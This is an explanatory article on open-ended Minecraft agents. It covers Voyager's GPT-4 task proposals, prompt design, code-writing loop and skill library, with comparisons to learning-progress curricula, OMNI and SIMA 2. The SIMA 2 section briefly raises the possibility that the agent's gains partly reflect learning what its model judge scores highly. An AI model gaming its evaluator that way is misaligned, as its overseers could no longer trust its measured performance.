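# Automatic Curricula and Skill Libraries in Open-Ended Minecraft Agents

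## Minecraft and the agents that play it by writing code

Minecraft is a video game in which a player moves through a world of cubic blocks, breaking and collecting them to make things. AI researchers have used it as a test environment for about a decade. In recent years, some have had large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, control the player. A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts such a model for the next step, carries it out and reports the result back to the model. The best-known example in Minecraft is Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). One part of Voyager proposes the next task, since the system is not given a list of goals. Another part writes a short program to carry out the task, and a third stores the programs that worked.

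### A world without a required goal

The Swedish studio Mojang released the full version of Minecraft in 2011 and has sold over 425 million copies. The game generates each new world from a random number, so worlds share the same rules but have different maps. One player may start in a forest and another in a desert with no trees in sight. In Survival mode, players have health and hunger bars, gather materials, and meet monsters that appear in the dark.

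Minecraft's rules set no overall goal. The game has an optional list of achievements and a dragon in a remote region called the End. Killing the dragon sets off the closing credits, but the player then returns to the world and can carry on indefinitely. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) say they chose Minecraft for *MineDojo*, a software framework for training and testing agents, because the game defines no reward to maximise and no fixed storyline. In reinforcement learning, the method behind many earlier game-playing systems, a reward is a numerical score that a program learns to raise by trial and error. Many video games supply that score, but in Minecraft a researcher has to invent one or find some other way of telling the agent what to try. Researchers call an environment open-ended if no fixed end state counts as finishing, and they use the same word for a run of an agent that has no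 such end state.

An open-ended environment can still contain any number of tasks that do finish. A task, in what follows, is one short, checkable objective, such as "Craft 1 stone pickaxe". Fan and colleagues assembled more than 3,000 objectives and sorted them by whether software can check the outcome. For 1,581 of them it can. Each of these comes with a success function

f : s → {0, 1}

which takes the current state of the world, s, and returns 1 if the objective is met and 0 if not. "Obtain 1 diamond" is easy to check this way, because the diamond is either in the inventory or absent from it. The other 1,560 objectives, which include building a haunted house with a zombie inside, have no such function, and Fan and colleagues scored them with a model trained on Minecraft videos. An agent that moves from task to task without supervision depends heavily on this distinction, since it has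 to establish whether it has succeeded before it goes on to something else.

### From wood to diamond

The strictest limit on this freedom is the order in which players must make tools. The pickaxe is often the first tool a player makes, from two sticks and three pieces of wood, according to *Taking Inventory* on the game's official website. Players need one to mine stone and ores, and its material also matters. According to Fandom's Minecraft wiki, some ores yield nothing when mined with a pickaxe of too low a grade, so breaking gold ore with a stone pickaxe produces no gold.

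A player who makes every tool from scratch cannot skip from wood to iron, because mining iron ore takes a stone pickaxe. Wang and colleagues listed the steps as ten tasks for an experiment in which a fixed list replaced the agent's own proposals. The first three tasks are to mine three wood logs, craft a crafting table (the workbench for larger items) and craft a wooden pickaxe. The player then uses the wooden pickaxe to mine eleven pieces of cobblestone, three for a stone pickaxe and eight for a furnace, which are the next two tasks. With the stone pickaxe the player mines three pieces of iron ore, smelts them in the furnace and crafts an iron pickaxe. The tenth task is to mine a diamond. Researchers usually count four levels in this "tech tree" (wood, stone, iron, diamond), although Fandom's current list of pickaxes also has copper, gold and netherite.

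Because of this structure, an agent that moves from wood to stone to iron is following the rules of the game as much as any preference, so the sequence alone is weak evidence of how it picks its tasks. The side branches are more informative. All three of Voyager's main exploration runs produced an iron pickaxe, but only the first produced green dye, only the second a spyglass and only the third a clock.

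The ladder is also common knowledge. Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 narrated YouTube videos about Minecraft, over 6,000 wiki pages and some 340,000 Reddit posts. Language models learn from text of this kind, and Wang and colleagues openly rely on what GPT-4, the OpenAI model inside Voyager, had already learned. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed *MineExplorer* as a test that could be solved with general common sense. Of the 3,382 Minecraft tasks they started with, they discarded 1,885, more than half, because they depended too much on the game's peculiar rules. A language model did the sorting, so the proportion is rough. It still suggests that a model that plays Minecraft well may rely heavily on recipes it saw in training, and that its ideas about what to do next may come partly from the habits of human players.

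### How a program plays the game

Some earlier systems learned to play as people do. VPT (2022), as described in *MineEvolve* (2026), learned from a large body of video to turn screen images into key presses and mouse movements. Voyager instead controls its character through *Mineflayer*, PrismarineJS's free JavaScript library for writing Minecraft bots. A Mineflayer bot joins a game server as a player would, but it exchanges data with the server directly and doesn't need a screen. The library keeps track of the surrounding blocks, nearby creatures and the bot's inventory. A programmer can search the world for any kind of block and get a result within milliseconds, or use ready-made commands to make the bot dig, craft, attack or open a chest.

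Wang and colleagues added a layer of helper functions on top. For example, the single line `mineBlock(bot, "stone", 3)` replaces a long series of key presses. It searches for stone within 32 blocks, sends the bot to three such blocks, breaks them and collects what they drop.

Each round of play begins with the agent's software turning the state of the game into text. In Voyager, this text lists the inventory with counts (such as 4 cobblestone, 1 furnace and 7 oak planks), the kinds of block and creature within 32 blocks, the type of landscape, the time of day, health and hunger on scales up to 20, and the bot's position as three coordinates. The software sends this to the language model together with the task and examples of the functions available. The model returns a plan and a JavaScript function. The software runs the function, and the bot acts. The software then sends the model the new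 state of the game, any messages the function printed and any error that stopped it, for another attempt. Wang and colleagues call one round of generating and running code a prompting iteration, and they measure Voyager's speed in these iterations instead of in minutes.

In one example, GPT-4 corrected a program using only text feedback. It had written the program to craft an "acacia axe". Minecraft players can make an axe from acacia planks, but the game calls it a "wooden axe", as it does an axe made from any other wood. The program stopped with an error because no item is named "acacia axe". The software included the error message in its next request to GPT-4, which returned a corrected program that made a wooden axe from acacia planks.

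### What the text interface leaves out

In this arrangement, the model receives no screen images and never operates a mouse or keyboard. The version of GPT-4 available to outside developers in early 2023 accepted only text. Wang and colleagues did not compare Voyager directly with agents that play from the screen because they thought Mineflayer's high-level commands would make the comparison unfair. They also said they were not trying to solve perception or motor control.

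Building is affected most because the report GPT-4 receives lists which kinds of block are near the bot but not how they fit together. GPT-4 can hardly tell whether a wall has a hole in it, so the prompt that asks for new tasks rules out building. Wang and colleagues still got Voyager to build a house and a Nether portal (a gateway to another region of the game) by having people criticise the result or break the job into steps.

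In other respects, the interface makes the game easier than it is for human players. The block search uses data about the world rather than what is visible from the bot's position, so it can find ore behind solid rock. The instructions to GPT-4 limit the search distance to 32 blocks and add "Do not cheat." Players normally drop everything when they die, but Voyager's bot comes back near the closest ground with its inventory intact. The results therefore concern planning and programming in a somewhat easier version of the game.

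Later models can take images as well as text, but Ju and colleagues found that much of the difficulty remains. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 78% of single-step tasks but only 24% of tasks with two to four steps, where the instruction left some of the necessary preparation unstated. Part of that drop arises because a task fails if any of its steps fails. But the share of individual steps that the model completed also fell, from 78% to 55%. Models were usually better at recognising what was in front of them than at deciding what had to happen next, which is the problem Voyager's task proposals are meant to solve.

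### Prompts, frozen models and embeddings

A language model's prompt is the text it receives for a single response. How the model continues that text depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers adjusted during training. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 over the internet, without access to its weights. The model was frozen, meaning that nothing that happened in the game changed its weights.

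To save on usage, Voyager's software also writes a new prompt for each request instead of continuing a conversation. The prompt combines the general instructions with the current details, and GPT-4 has no record of earlier play except what the software includes there.

In Voyager, "learning" refers to changes outside the model. The software keeps a list of completed and failed tasks and a growing store of programs, while the bot accumulates possessions in the game. Wang and colleagues set the temperature, a parameter that controls how random the model's output is, to zero for everything except proposing tasks, where they used 0.1. The same prompt should then produce nearly the same answer, so if the agent behaves differently in its hundredth round than in its first, the cause must be almost entirely a change in the prompt or the game world. This makes Voyager easier to examine than an agent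 trained by reinforcement learning, which stores what it learns across its weights. A person can open Voyager's stored programs, read them and delete them, although what GPT-4 learned in training is still as hard to inspect as before.

A store of programs is useful only if the software can find the right one, and for this it uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. A common measure of similarity between two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

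cos θ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge. A search for help with fighting a spider can then turn up a program whose description mentions zombies, even though the two texts share few words.

### Voyager and the two questions it raises

Voyager came from eight researchers at NVIDIA, Caltech, Stanford, the University of Texas at Austin and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Six of them had worked on MineDojo the year before, and Voyager's game environment builds on that framework. Voyager has three components. The automatic curriculum proposes the next task based on the agent's situation and its record so far. The skill library is a searchable store of skills, which are programs that carried out a task and that later programs can call. The iterative prompting mechanism writes, runs and revises code until a separate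 request to GPT-4 returns the judgement that the task is done, a step called self-verification, or until the attempts run out. The preprint reports that Voyager found 3.3 times as many distinct items as the best competing agent, while the abstract in the NeurIPS listing gives the figure as 3.1.

Wang and colleagues wrote a standing aim into the curriculum's prompt, which was to discover as many diverse things as possible. GPT-4 proposed each task under that aim, and the researchers never asked for specific items such as a clock or a spyglass. The tasks might be the agent's own goals in some meaningful sense, or they might be steps in carrying out an aim that its designers gave it, much as an employee with broad discretion still works to somebody else's brief.

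The other question is how the growing skill library affects the agent over the course of a run. GPT-4 itself stays the same, but each prompt for a new program includes old ones from the library. A larger library may just let the agent do the same things faster. It may also influence what the agent attempts, so that skills learned in the first hour still shape its behaviour much later.

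## How the agent proposes its next task

In machine learning, a curriculum is the order in which a system trains on tasks, usually with easy ones before the ones that build on them. In an automatic curriculum, an algorithm chooses each task while the system is learning. One reason to use one is that choosing tasks at random can waste most of the training effort. *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical list of N tasks in which a system that has mastered one task can learn the next, but not the one after that. With random selection, only one attempt in N is on a task from which the system can learn anything new. For a hundred tasks, that wastes about 99% of the effort.

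In Voyager's automatic curriculum, GPT-4 writes each task in words rather than choosing from a list. Voyager's software assembles a new prompt for GPT-4 whenever the agent finishes a task or gives up on one after four rounds of code generation.

### What GPT-4 receives

The prompt opens with fixed instructions in the player's voice, which give GPT-4 the role of an assistant who tells "me" what to do next. The player's "ultimate goal" has three parts: to find as wide a variety of things as it can, to complete an equally wide variety of tasks, and to play Minecraft better than anyone else in the world. Wang and colleagues quote only the first aim in the main text of their paper. Becoming the best player is a somewhat different aim, since a player could excel at combat or mining without much variety.

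The text report on the agent's situation follows the instructions. It covers the bot's inventory, surroundings and equipment, the chests it has seen and any blocks it passed recently. Some lines also advise GPT-4 to ask the player to put on better armour if the inventory holds any, or to look inside an unopened chest if there is one nearby. A task such as "Equip iron helmet" may therefore come from a hint in the prompt as much as from GPT-4's own assessment.

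The prompt to GPT-4 then lists the tasks the agent has completed and, under the heading "Failed tasks that are too hard", the tasks it has failed. The lists don't include success rates.

In the pseudocode that Wang and colleagues published, the step that proposes a task has two inputs, the agent's state and its record of completed and failed tasks. The prompt does not include code from the skill library, which the software searches only after it has a task. The library can still influence proposals indirectly, because if an old program helps the agent finish a task, the next prompt to GPT-4 lists that task as completed and may show new items in the agent's inventory.

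The prompt can also include questions and answers about the game. To produce them, the software sends the state report and the record to GPT-3.5, an older and much cheaper model, and requests five to ten questions that would help choose a task. Each question comes with a concept, such as "sparse jungle", which the software uses to look up a page in MineDojo's wiki collection. GPT-3.5 then answers each question using that page. Wang and colleagues consider the lookup optional because GPT-3.5 already had good knowledge of the game.

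The questions must make sense without knowledge of the bot's situation, so "What are the items that I can find in the sparse jungle?" is acceptable but "Is there any water source nearby?" is not. One sample question is about which tasks to try after crafting a wooden pickaxe. GPT-3.5's answer to a question like that may include the next step of the tech tree before GPT-4 starts reasoning about it.

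### The warm-up schedule

The software gives GPT-4 this information in stages, adding more as the agent completes more tasks.

| Completed tasks | What the software adds to the prompt |
|---|---|
| 0 | Core inventory (logs, planks, sticks, crafting table, furnace, dirt, coal, pickaxes, swords and axes), equipment, nearby blocks, position |
| 5 | Nearby creatures |
| 7 | Full inventory |
| 10 | Blocks seen recently, biome (type of landscape) |
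| 15 | Health, hunger, time of day, questions and answers |

Wang and colleagues introduced the schedule so that the agent would learn basic skills before more intricate and varied ones. It steers the early part of a run quite strongly. GPT-4 receives no list of creatures to hunt until the agent has completed five tasks, and no information about the bot's hunger or whether it is night until fifteen. Before then, it receives mostly information about wood, basic tools and nearby blocks.

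Wang and colleagues write that a good agent in a desert should harvest sand and cactus before iron. But the schedule leaves the biome out of the prompt for the first ten tasks, so GPT-4 would have to infer from the nearby blocks that the bot is in a desert. The team used the same schedule in every experiment and never removed it to measure its effect, so it is unclear how much of the sensible early order comes from GPT-4's judgement and how much from the schedule.

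### The eight criteria

The fixed instructions also include eight criteria for a good proposal. In paraphrase, they are:

1. Act as a mentor and base the next task on the player's current learning progress.
2. Be very specific about what to collect, craft or kill.
3. Give one short phrase in a set format, such as "Mine [quantity] [block]" or "Craft [quantity] [item]".
4. Do not choose a task that is too hard for the player's present resources and skills.
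5. Choose something novel and interesting. The player should look for rare resources, upgrade equipment with better materials and discover new things, and should not keep doing the same thing.
6. Repeat a task only if the player needs more resources for a harder one.
7. Do not ask the player to build or dig a shelter, even at night, because the player wants to explore and not stay in one place.
8. Avoid tasks that require information beyond the player's status to verify. This excludes all placing, building, planting and trading.

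The demands for novelty and manageable difficulty can conflict. A diamond is more novel than another log, but an agent with a wooden pickaxe cannot mine it. Wang and colleagues set no numerical trade-off between novelty and difficulty and leave the balance to GPT-4, but they explicitly tell it to upgrade tools with better materials. An agent that goes from wood to stone to iron is following its prompt as well as the rules of the game, so the sequence is even weaker evidence of a preference.

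The ban on shelters suits an agent that keeps its inventory when it dies. If it stays out at night, it loses some time but keeps exploring.

Wang and colleagues excluded building and similar tasks because GPT-4 cannot check shapes and positions from the text report. The prompt lists "Dig a 2x1x2 hole" as an example of a bad task. This restriction removes a large part of the game. *VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) describes building as one of Minecraft's two main pursuits, alongside gathering resources for better tools. Smyth and Suglia replaced the lines that discourage building with encouragement to build, switched to GPT-4o (a later OpenAI model that accepts images) and gave it screenshots. The modified agent built an average of 2.75 different structures in 50 iterations. The lack of building in Voyager's own runs is therefore not evidence that a language model is disinclined to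 propose it, although the screenshots and several other prompt changes also contributed to the modified agent's building.

Even a short task such as "Mine 3 wood logs" can be ambiguous, because it might mean three more logs or three in total. Smyth and Suglia found that their agent made mistakes about what it already had. They changed the instructions so that GPT-4o would state the total required.

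GPT-4 has to write out its reasoning before it names a task. In the prompt's sample response, the reasoning is that the inventory is empty, so the agent should chop down a tree, and the task is "Obtain a wood log." Wang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.1 for this step, rather than zero, to encourage some diversity.

### From an inventory to a task

Wang and colleagues give a sample inventory that shows how the criteria narrow the choice of task. The bot has 4 pieces of cobblestone, 1 furnace, 1 stone pickaxe, 7 oak planks, 6 blocks of dirt, 1 wooden pickaxe, 1 crafting table, 4 pieces of raw iron and 1 piece of coal. Suppose it has completed seven tasks, most recently mining the iron.

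"Mine 1 diamond" would be new, but it is too hard because the bot has no iron pickaxe. "Mine 4 cobblestone" is easy but repeats earlier work for no clear purpose. "Place 1 furnace" starts with a forbidden word. "Smelt 4 raw iron" is a good proposal. It has the right format, the bot already has the furnace, coal and raw iron, and a text-only check can find the resulting ingots in the inventory. The bot could then craft an iron pickaxe from three of the ingots and two sticks made from the planks. "Craft 1 iron pickaxe" would be an equally valid proposal, with the smelting left to the program, so the criteria allow more than one choice.

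If the same bot had completed one task fewer, it might get a worse proposal. The software would still be sending GPT-4 only the core inventory, which includes the furnace and the coal but not the raw iron. GPT-4 might then send the bot to mine iron even though it already had some, unless the list of completed tasks showed that it had iron. Mining iron ore is the seventh task in the ten-step list that Wang and colleagues wrote for comparison, so an agent that followed that order would have its full inventory in the prompt just when it first had iron to smelt.

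### Random and hand-written orders

To test what the curriculum contributes, Wang and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system. One used a random curriculum, which picked each new task at random from 101 items that Voyager had obtained. The number of distinct items the agent discovered fell by 93%. Voyager normally found 63 items in 160 prompting iterations, so a drop of that size would leave four or five.

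Voyager had already obtained all 101 items, so each was obtainable, and Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse under random ordering to tasks that came up before the agent was ready. This is strong evidence that order matters in a game with a tech tree, but weaker evidence for the value of GPT-4's judgement. A simple rule, such as choosing an item whose ingredients are already in the inventory, would also avoid most of the hopeless attempts, but Wang and colleagues did not test such a rule.

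The manual curriculum, the ten tasks that lead from three wood logs to a diamond, also did worse than GPT-4's proposals. Wang and colleagues explain that a hand-written list takes expertise to design and ignores the agent's current situation. But the comparison favored GPT-4, because the list was a route to one diamond and the score was the number of different items found. Ten tasks of that kind yield about ten kinds of item plus a few by-products such as planks and sticks, so even a perfect run would have finished far below the 63 items found with GPT-4's proposals. The result was therefore predictable, and it leaves open how GPT-4 would compare with an expert trying to write a varied list.

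*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) compares automatic and manual curricula on more even terms, also in Minecraft. The agent had to reach a target through rooms separated by lava and walls. The manual curriculum had five steps leading up to the final layout, on which both methods were scored. An agent trained only on that layout made no progress, while the two curricula performed about equally well over three runs. The setting was much simpler than Voyager's, but the result suggests that an automatic curriculum has no inherent advantage over a manual one designed for the test.

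Another comparison in the Voyager paper may be more informative about the curriculum than the one with the manual list. Wang and colleagues adapted Reflexion, an earlier agent design in which a language model reflects on its mistakes, and gave it the same state report, error messages and self-verification as Voyager. They told it to "explore the world and get as many items as possible". It collected five kinds of item in each of three runs and never made a wooden tool. Voyager without its skill library made an iron tool in all three of its runs, after 29 iterations on average. In the paper's table of components, these two agents differ only in the automatic curriculum. Differences in how they rewrite code may also have contributed, but the gap is very large, and Reflexion's five items are close to what Voyager would have collected with the random curriculum. A GPT-4 agent in this game apparently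 made little progress on a broad aim until something divided it into small tasks.

### Proposals that cannot succeed

GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks. Wang and colleagues mention a "copper sword" and a "copper chestplate", neither of which existed in the game. The mistake is understandable because Minecraft has copper ingots, and it has iron and gold swords. The example is now dated, since Fandom's current list of pickaxes includes a copper one. A model may therefore also be wrong about what is possible because it learned about a different version of the game.

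Voyager does not check a proposed task before the agent tries it. The agent can spend four iterations on an impossible item, 2.5% of a 160-iteration run, before the software adds it to the list of failed tasks. That list, labeled as tasks that are too hard, also includes tasks that failed only because the agent lacked a tool. Retrying those makes sense, and Wang and colleagues count the curriculum's ability to return to failed tasks later as a strength. But GPT-4 is not told which failed tasks are worth retrying.

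### Choosing tasks by measured progress

Other systems choose tasks based on the agent's measured performance, commonly its success rate on each task. The designers set a lower limit, below which a task counts as too hard, and an upper limit, above which it counts as too easy. The agent practises mainly the tasks with success rates between these limits.

Kanitscheider and colleagues, then at OpenAI, object that a middling success rate doesn't always mean there is something left to learn. An agent can collect jungle planks only if it starts in a jungle. If that happens in 20% of games, its success rate can't exceed 20%, however skilled it becomes, and a rule that picks tasks whose success rate falls between set limits may keep selecting this one. They measured learning progress instead, meaning the recent change in the success rate. Wang and colleagues describe this curriculum as one "based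 on success rates", which is accurate only loosely, since the change is computed from them.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, write the measure as

ALP(g) = | C_now(g) − C_before(g) |

where C_now(g) is the estimated probability that the agent achieves goal g at present and C_before(g) is the estimate from a fixed number of updates earlier. ALP stands for absolute learning progress. The absolute value means that a decline counts as much as an improvement, so that the agent goes back to things it is forgetting. Kanitscheider and colleagues tried counting only improvements, and their agent went through cycles in which it forgot and rediscovered a large share of its items.

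The made-up figures below show how the measure distributes practice among four tasks.

| Task | Earlier estimate | Current estimate | ALP | Share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine a wood log | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0% |
| Obtain jungle planks | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Smelt raw iron | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 75% |
| Craft a stone sword | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 25% |

The shares are proportional to ALP, so smelting gets 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. The log is too easy to teach the agent anything and the planks depend on luck, so neither gets any time. An agent that always chose tasks this way would never discover that a neglected task had become learnable. Gaven and colleagues therefore have their agent choose all its goals at random at first, and eventually only 20% of them. At 20%, smelting would get 65% of the practice, the stone sword 25%, and the other two tasks 5% each.

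Kanitscheider and colleagues trained a Minecraft agent by reinforcement learning to obtain any of 107 items on command. Their best version reached 82 of them with a success rate above 5%, compared with 17 for an agent that practised items at random. The curriculum explains only part of the difference, because the better agent also received a bonus for obtaining items it had not yet mastered, whatever item it had been told to get. This bonus improved results even with random practice. They ran each version only once, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, and they call the study "partial work".

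Choosing tasks of middling difficulty can also work. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in a text-based kitchen where the hardest goals involved freezing and boiling water. Performance improved significantly when the agent pursued sequences of goals at which it was moderately competent and then took some random actions. The agent chose only among goals it had already reached at least once, perhaps by accident, so it never faced impossible tasks, which make this rule, like any other, harder to apply.

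Gaven and colleagues studied how an agent can choose goals when most of them are impossible. In their text-based game, an agent can pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals, but most combinations of instruction and available objects cannot work. The agent cannot grow a lion, for example, if there is no water for the plants that come earlier in the food chain. They trained a small language model for half a million episodes on 25,000 goals, 80% of them impossible. Estimating progress separately for each goal would take far too many attempts, so a second copy of the model learned to predict the agent's success from the wording of the goal and the objects in the scene. A result on one goal then changes the estimates for similar goals. Of the methods that had no expert help, this was the only one to reach a success rate of at least 90% in every category of achievable goal. A competing method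 learned faster, but the researchers had given it the categories, with the impossible goals already set apart.

A system of this kind would soon stop trying to craft a copper sword, because its success rate would stay at zero. Voyager cannot use the method as it stands, because it rarely has more than one or two results for any task, too few to estimate a rate, and because GPT-4's weights don't improve with practice. The "learning progress" in the first of its eight criteria is an ordinary phrase that GPT-4 interprets from the lists of tasks. Voyager relies instead on GPT-4's prior knowledge of the game. That knowledge let it find a workable order within 160 iterations, whereas Gaven and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of episodes, though with a far smaller model and a harder set of goals. But Voyager doesn't measure whether GPT-4 judges difficulty correctly.

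### Interest and novelty

A task chosen for learning progress may still be pointless. An agent could make steady progress at collecting exactly 17 blocks of dirt, then 18, then 19. *OMNI* (2023) proposes using a foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data, to judge which learnable tasks are also interesting. The reasoning is that "interesting" and "worthwhile" are hard to define in a formula, but a model trained on vast amounts of human writing has learned a usable sense of both. The same reasoning underlies the words "novel and interesting" in Voyager's prompt.

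*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) checks each new task in a separate step. A model first writes the task from a prompt containing a small batch of related earlier ones, since the whole archive would not fit. The software then retrieves the most similar tasks in the archive, and a model judges whether the new one is interesting by comparison. One argument for the extra step is that models are often better at evaluating ideas than at producing good ones. Voyager instead uses a single request to GPT-4. The prompt includes the list of completed tasks and an instruction to avoid repetition, but if GPT-4 still proposed a near-copy of an old task, the agent would carry it out.

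Wang and colleagues call their approach "an in-context form of *novelty search*". Novelty search comes from evolutionary computing, where programs improve through repeated variation and selection. It favours candidates whose behaviour differs most from that of earlier candidates, rather than those that come closest to an objective. This difference is typically measured as the average distance to the nearest examples in an archive. The idea is that unusual behaviours can lead to results that a direct search would miss.

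Voyager resembles novelty search in that it seeks variety and keeps a record of what it has done. "In-context" means that GPT-4 makes the comparison while reading the prompt. It works from a list of task names and its understanding of the word "novel", without novelty search's archive of behaviours, distance measure or population of candidates. Several of the eight criteria are also unrelated to novelty, such as upgrading equipment and keeping to tasks that are easy to verify. "A curriculum prompted for novelty" would therefore be a more exact description. Kanitscheider and colleagues more modestly call their own bonus "similar to novelty search". That bonus disappears once the agent can reliably obtain an item, so it depends on a measurement of what the agent can already do.

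### Proposals that change the model

Voyager's proposals leave GPT-4 unchanged, but in *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) use proposed tasks to train the agent's weights. SIMA 2 is a version of Google's Gemini model that plays three-dimensional games from screen images, with a keyboard and mouse. A separate Gemini model, the task setter, looks at the current state of the game and proposes a task the agent can probably achieve from there. After SIMA 2 attempts the task, another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, based on whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The SIMA Team had adjusted the scoring instructions until the results matched human preferences on a small set of recordings. The team trains SIMA 2 on its own scored attempts and repeats the process.

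The SIMA Team tested the loop in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not seen in training. To isolate the effect of practice, they began with a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. Scores rose with each round of training until every task passed 50, and on some tasks the agent outscored recordings of human players. Because people had supplied the tasks, this result supports the scoring and training but doesn't show that Gemini chooses useful tasks. The scores also came from the same kind of judge that had guided the training, so part of the gain could come from the agent learning what that kind of judge scores highly. The team claims that with the full loop, which includes generated tasks, the agent can learn new skills by itself in an unfamiliar game.

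The SIMA Team can steer the task setter by rewriting its prompt or by giving it the agent's latest test results, so that it proposes more practice where the agent is weak. They add that the task setter could track the agent's performance during play and favour tasks likely to bring learning progress. This would combine a language model's suggestions with the kind of measurement that Voyager lacks. The choice of tasks also matters more in SIMA 2 than in Voyager. A poor proposal wastes a few of Voyager's iterations and leaves one line in its record, which a person can delete. In SIMA 2, the attempt can become training data, and its effect on the weights is much harder to find and undo.

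## How a skill is written, checked, stored and found again

After GPT-4 proposes a task, Voyager has up to four prompting iterations to write a program that completes it. If a program works, Voyager adds it to the skill library, so the library's quality depends on how Voyager decides that a program has worked.

### One task, up to four attempts

In shortened form, the loop that Wang and colleagues published looks like this:

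```
get a task from the curriculum
repeat up to 4 times:
    find the 5 stored programs that best match the task
    GPT-4 writes a program, with those 5 as examples
    the bot runs it
    collect the new state, game messages and errors
    a separate GPT-4 request compares the new state with the task
    if the verdict is "success", stop repeating
if the verdict was "success":
    store the program and list the task as completed
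otherwise:
    list the task as failed
```

Suppose the task is "Smelt 4 raw iron" and the bot has the sample inventory from the previous section, which includes a furnace, one coal, four raw iron and seven planks. The software gets general advice on the task from GPT-3.5 and uses it to search the library. A bot that has completed seven tasks has about seven stored programs, so the search returns most of the library.

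GPT-4 then receives the task, the advice, the state report, the helper functions and the five stored programs. It has to write a step-by-step plan before the code. Its first program might go straight to smelting. That program would stop with an error, because the smelting helper needs a furnace placed nearby and the bot's furnace is in its inventory. The bot picks up its furnace and crafting table after every program.

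For the second attempt, the software adds the failed program and its feedback to the prompt, and GPT-4 has to explain what went wrong before it writes a new plan. When a program fails without crashing, the helper functions may still return a useful message, such as that the bot needs seven more iron ingots for a chestplate. The software also adds these messages to the next library search, so a message about missing planks can bring up a program that makes planks.

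The second program places the furnace and smelts the iron, using planks as fuel. The new state report lists four iron ingots. The separate GPT-4 request, which Wang and colleagues call the critic, receives this report and returns "success". The software then stores the second program and discards the first.

Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as fuel, although it does not burn in Minecraft, and sometimes called helper functions that did not exist. It still wrote much better code than GPT-3.5. The full GPT-4 version found 5.7 times as many distinct items as a version in which GPT-3.5 wrote the code and GPT-4 proposed and checked the tasks.

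### Finding a stored program

When a program passes the check, the software sends its code to GPT-3.5, which writes a description of at most six sentences. In Wang and colleagues' sample, the program mines eight pieces of cobblestone. Its description says that the program uses a wooden pickaxe, crafts one if the bot has none, and explores until it finds stone. Another OpenAI model converts the description into an embedding, and the software stores the program under that embedding.

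The software searches the library by computing an embedding of GPT-3.5's advice and the latest game messages, then returning the five programs whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings. The search compares English text with English text, which is probably easier than matching English with JavaScript.

In 309 test searches, the right program came first 80.2% of the time and was among the first five 96.5% of the time. Sending GPT-4 five programs instead of one reduces the misses from about one search in five to one in 29, but makes the prompt longer. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they decided which program was right or how many programs the library held. Their figures also don't measure whether the program works or whether GPT-4 uses it well.

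Other work confirms that the choice of examples matters. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots and other physical systems, describes a test of LYRA, a robot system that stores skills as Python functions. LYRA succeeded 93% of the time when it searched its library for relevant entries, but only 66% when its prompt contained random entries.

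One weakness of Voyager's index is that GPT-3.5 writes each description from the code alone. The description covers what the program is supposed to do, but not how often it has worked or under what conditions.

### Programs that call other programs

The `craftWoodenPlanks` skill shows how one stored program can build on another. This version is shorter than the original and uses a simplified inventory check:

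```javascript
async function craftWoodenPlanks(bot) {
  // logNames and plankNames list 7 kinds of wood
  // in the same order
  const log = logNames.find(name => has(bot, name));
  if (!log) {
    await mineWoodLog(bot);   // another stored skill
  }
  const plank = plankNames[logNames.indexOf(log)];
  await craftItem(bot, plank, 1);   // makes 4 planks
}
```

The `craftWoodenPlanks` program looks for any of seven kinds of log in the inventory. If it finds none, it calls `mineWoodLog`, a skill the agent had learned earlier, so GPT-4 did not have to work out again how to find and cut down a tree. It then picks the matching kind of plank, so that birch logs become birch planks, and crafts four of them. A later program for making a chest could call `craftWoodenPlanks` in the same way, and programs for quite complex tasks could be built up like this. But each program inherits any fault in the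 programs it calls.

`smeltFiveRawIron` is much narrower:

```javascript
async function smeltFiveRawIron(bot) {
  if (!has(bot, "furnace")) {
    await craftFurnace(bot);   // another stored skill
  }
  const spot = await findSuitablePosition(bot);
  if (!spot) return;
  await placeItem(bot, "furnace", spot);
  await smeltItem(bot, "raw_iron", "coal", 5);
}
```

The skill also calls another skill to craft a furnace if the bot has none. But it always smelts five pieces of iron with coal, and never checks that the bot has enough of either. The bot in the earlier example, which had four pieces of iron and one of coal, could not use the skill unchanged. The smelting helper in the prompt loads one piece of fuel per item, so the bot's coal would run out after the first ingot.

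GPT-4's instructions for writing code call for "generic and reusable" functions that make no strong assumptions about the inventory. But they also require the main function to take the bot as its only argument, so a later program can't pass it a number or a type of fuel. The tasks also encourage narrow functions, since they usually name a quantity and the critic checks only that quantity. Other programs in the library have names like `catchFiveFishSafely` and `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`. The second equips an iron pickaxe without checking that the bot owns one.

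A narrow program can still be useful as an example. GPT-4 can use `smeltFiveRawIron` to write a new program that smelts four pieces of iron with a different fuel, keeping the step that places the furnace before smelting. Much of the library's value may come from this kind of adaptation, which is possible even when the old program would not work in the new situation.

### What "verified" means

Wang and colleagues say that Voyager stores verified skills. In practice, a skill is verified if the agent ran the program once and GPT-4, given a report of the agent's final state, classified the task as done.

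The critic receives the task, GPT-3.5's advice and the state report without its lists of nearby creatures and recently seen blocks. It does not receive the program, the error messages or the state before the program ran. It responds with reasoning, a true-or-false verdict and, after a failure, advice on what to do differently.

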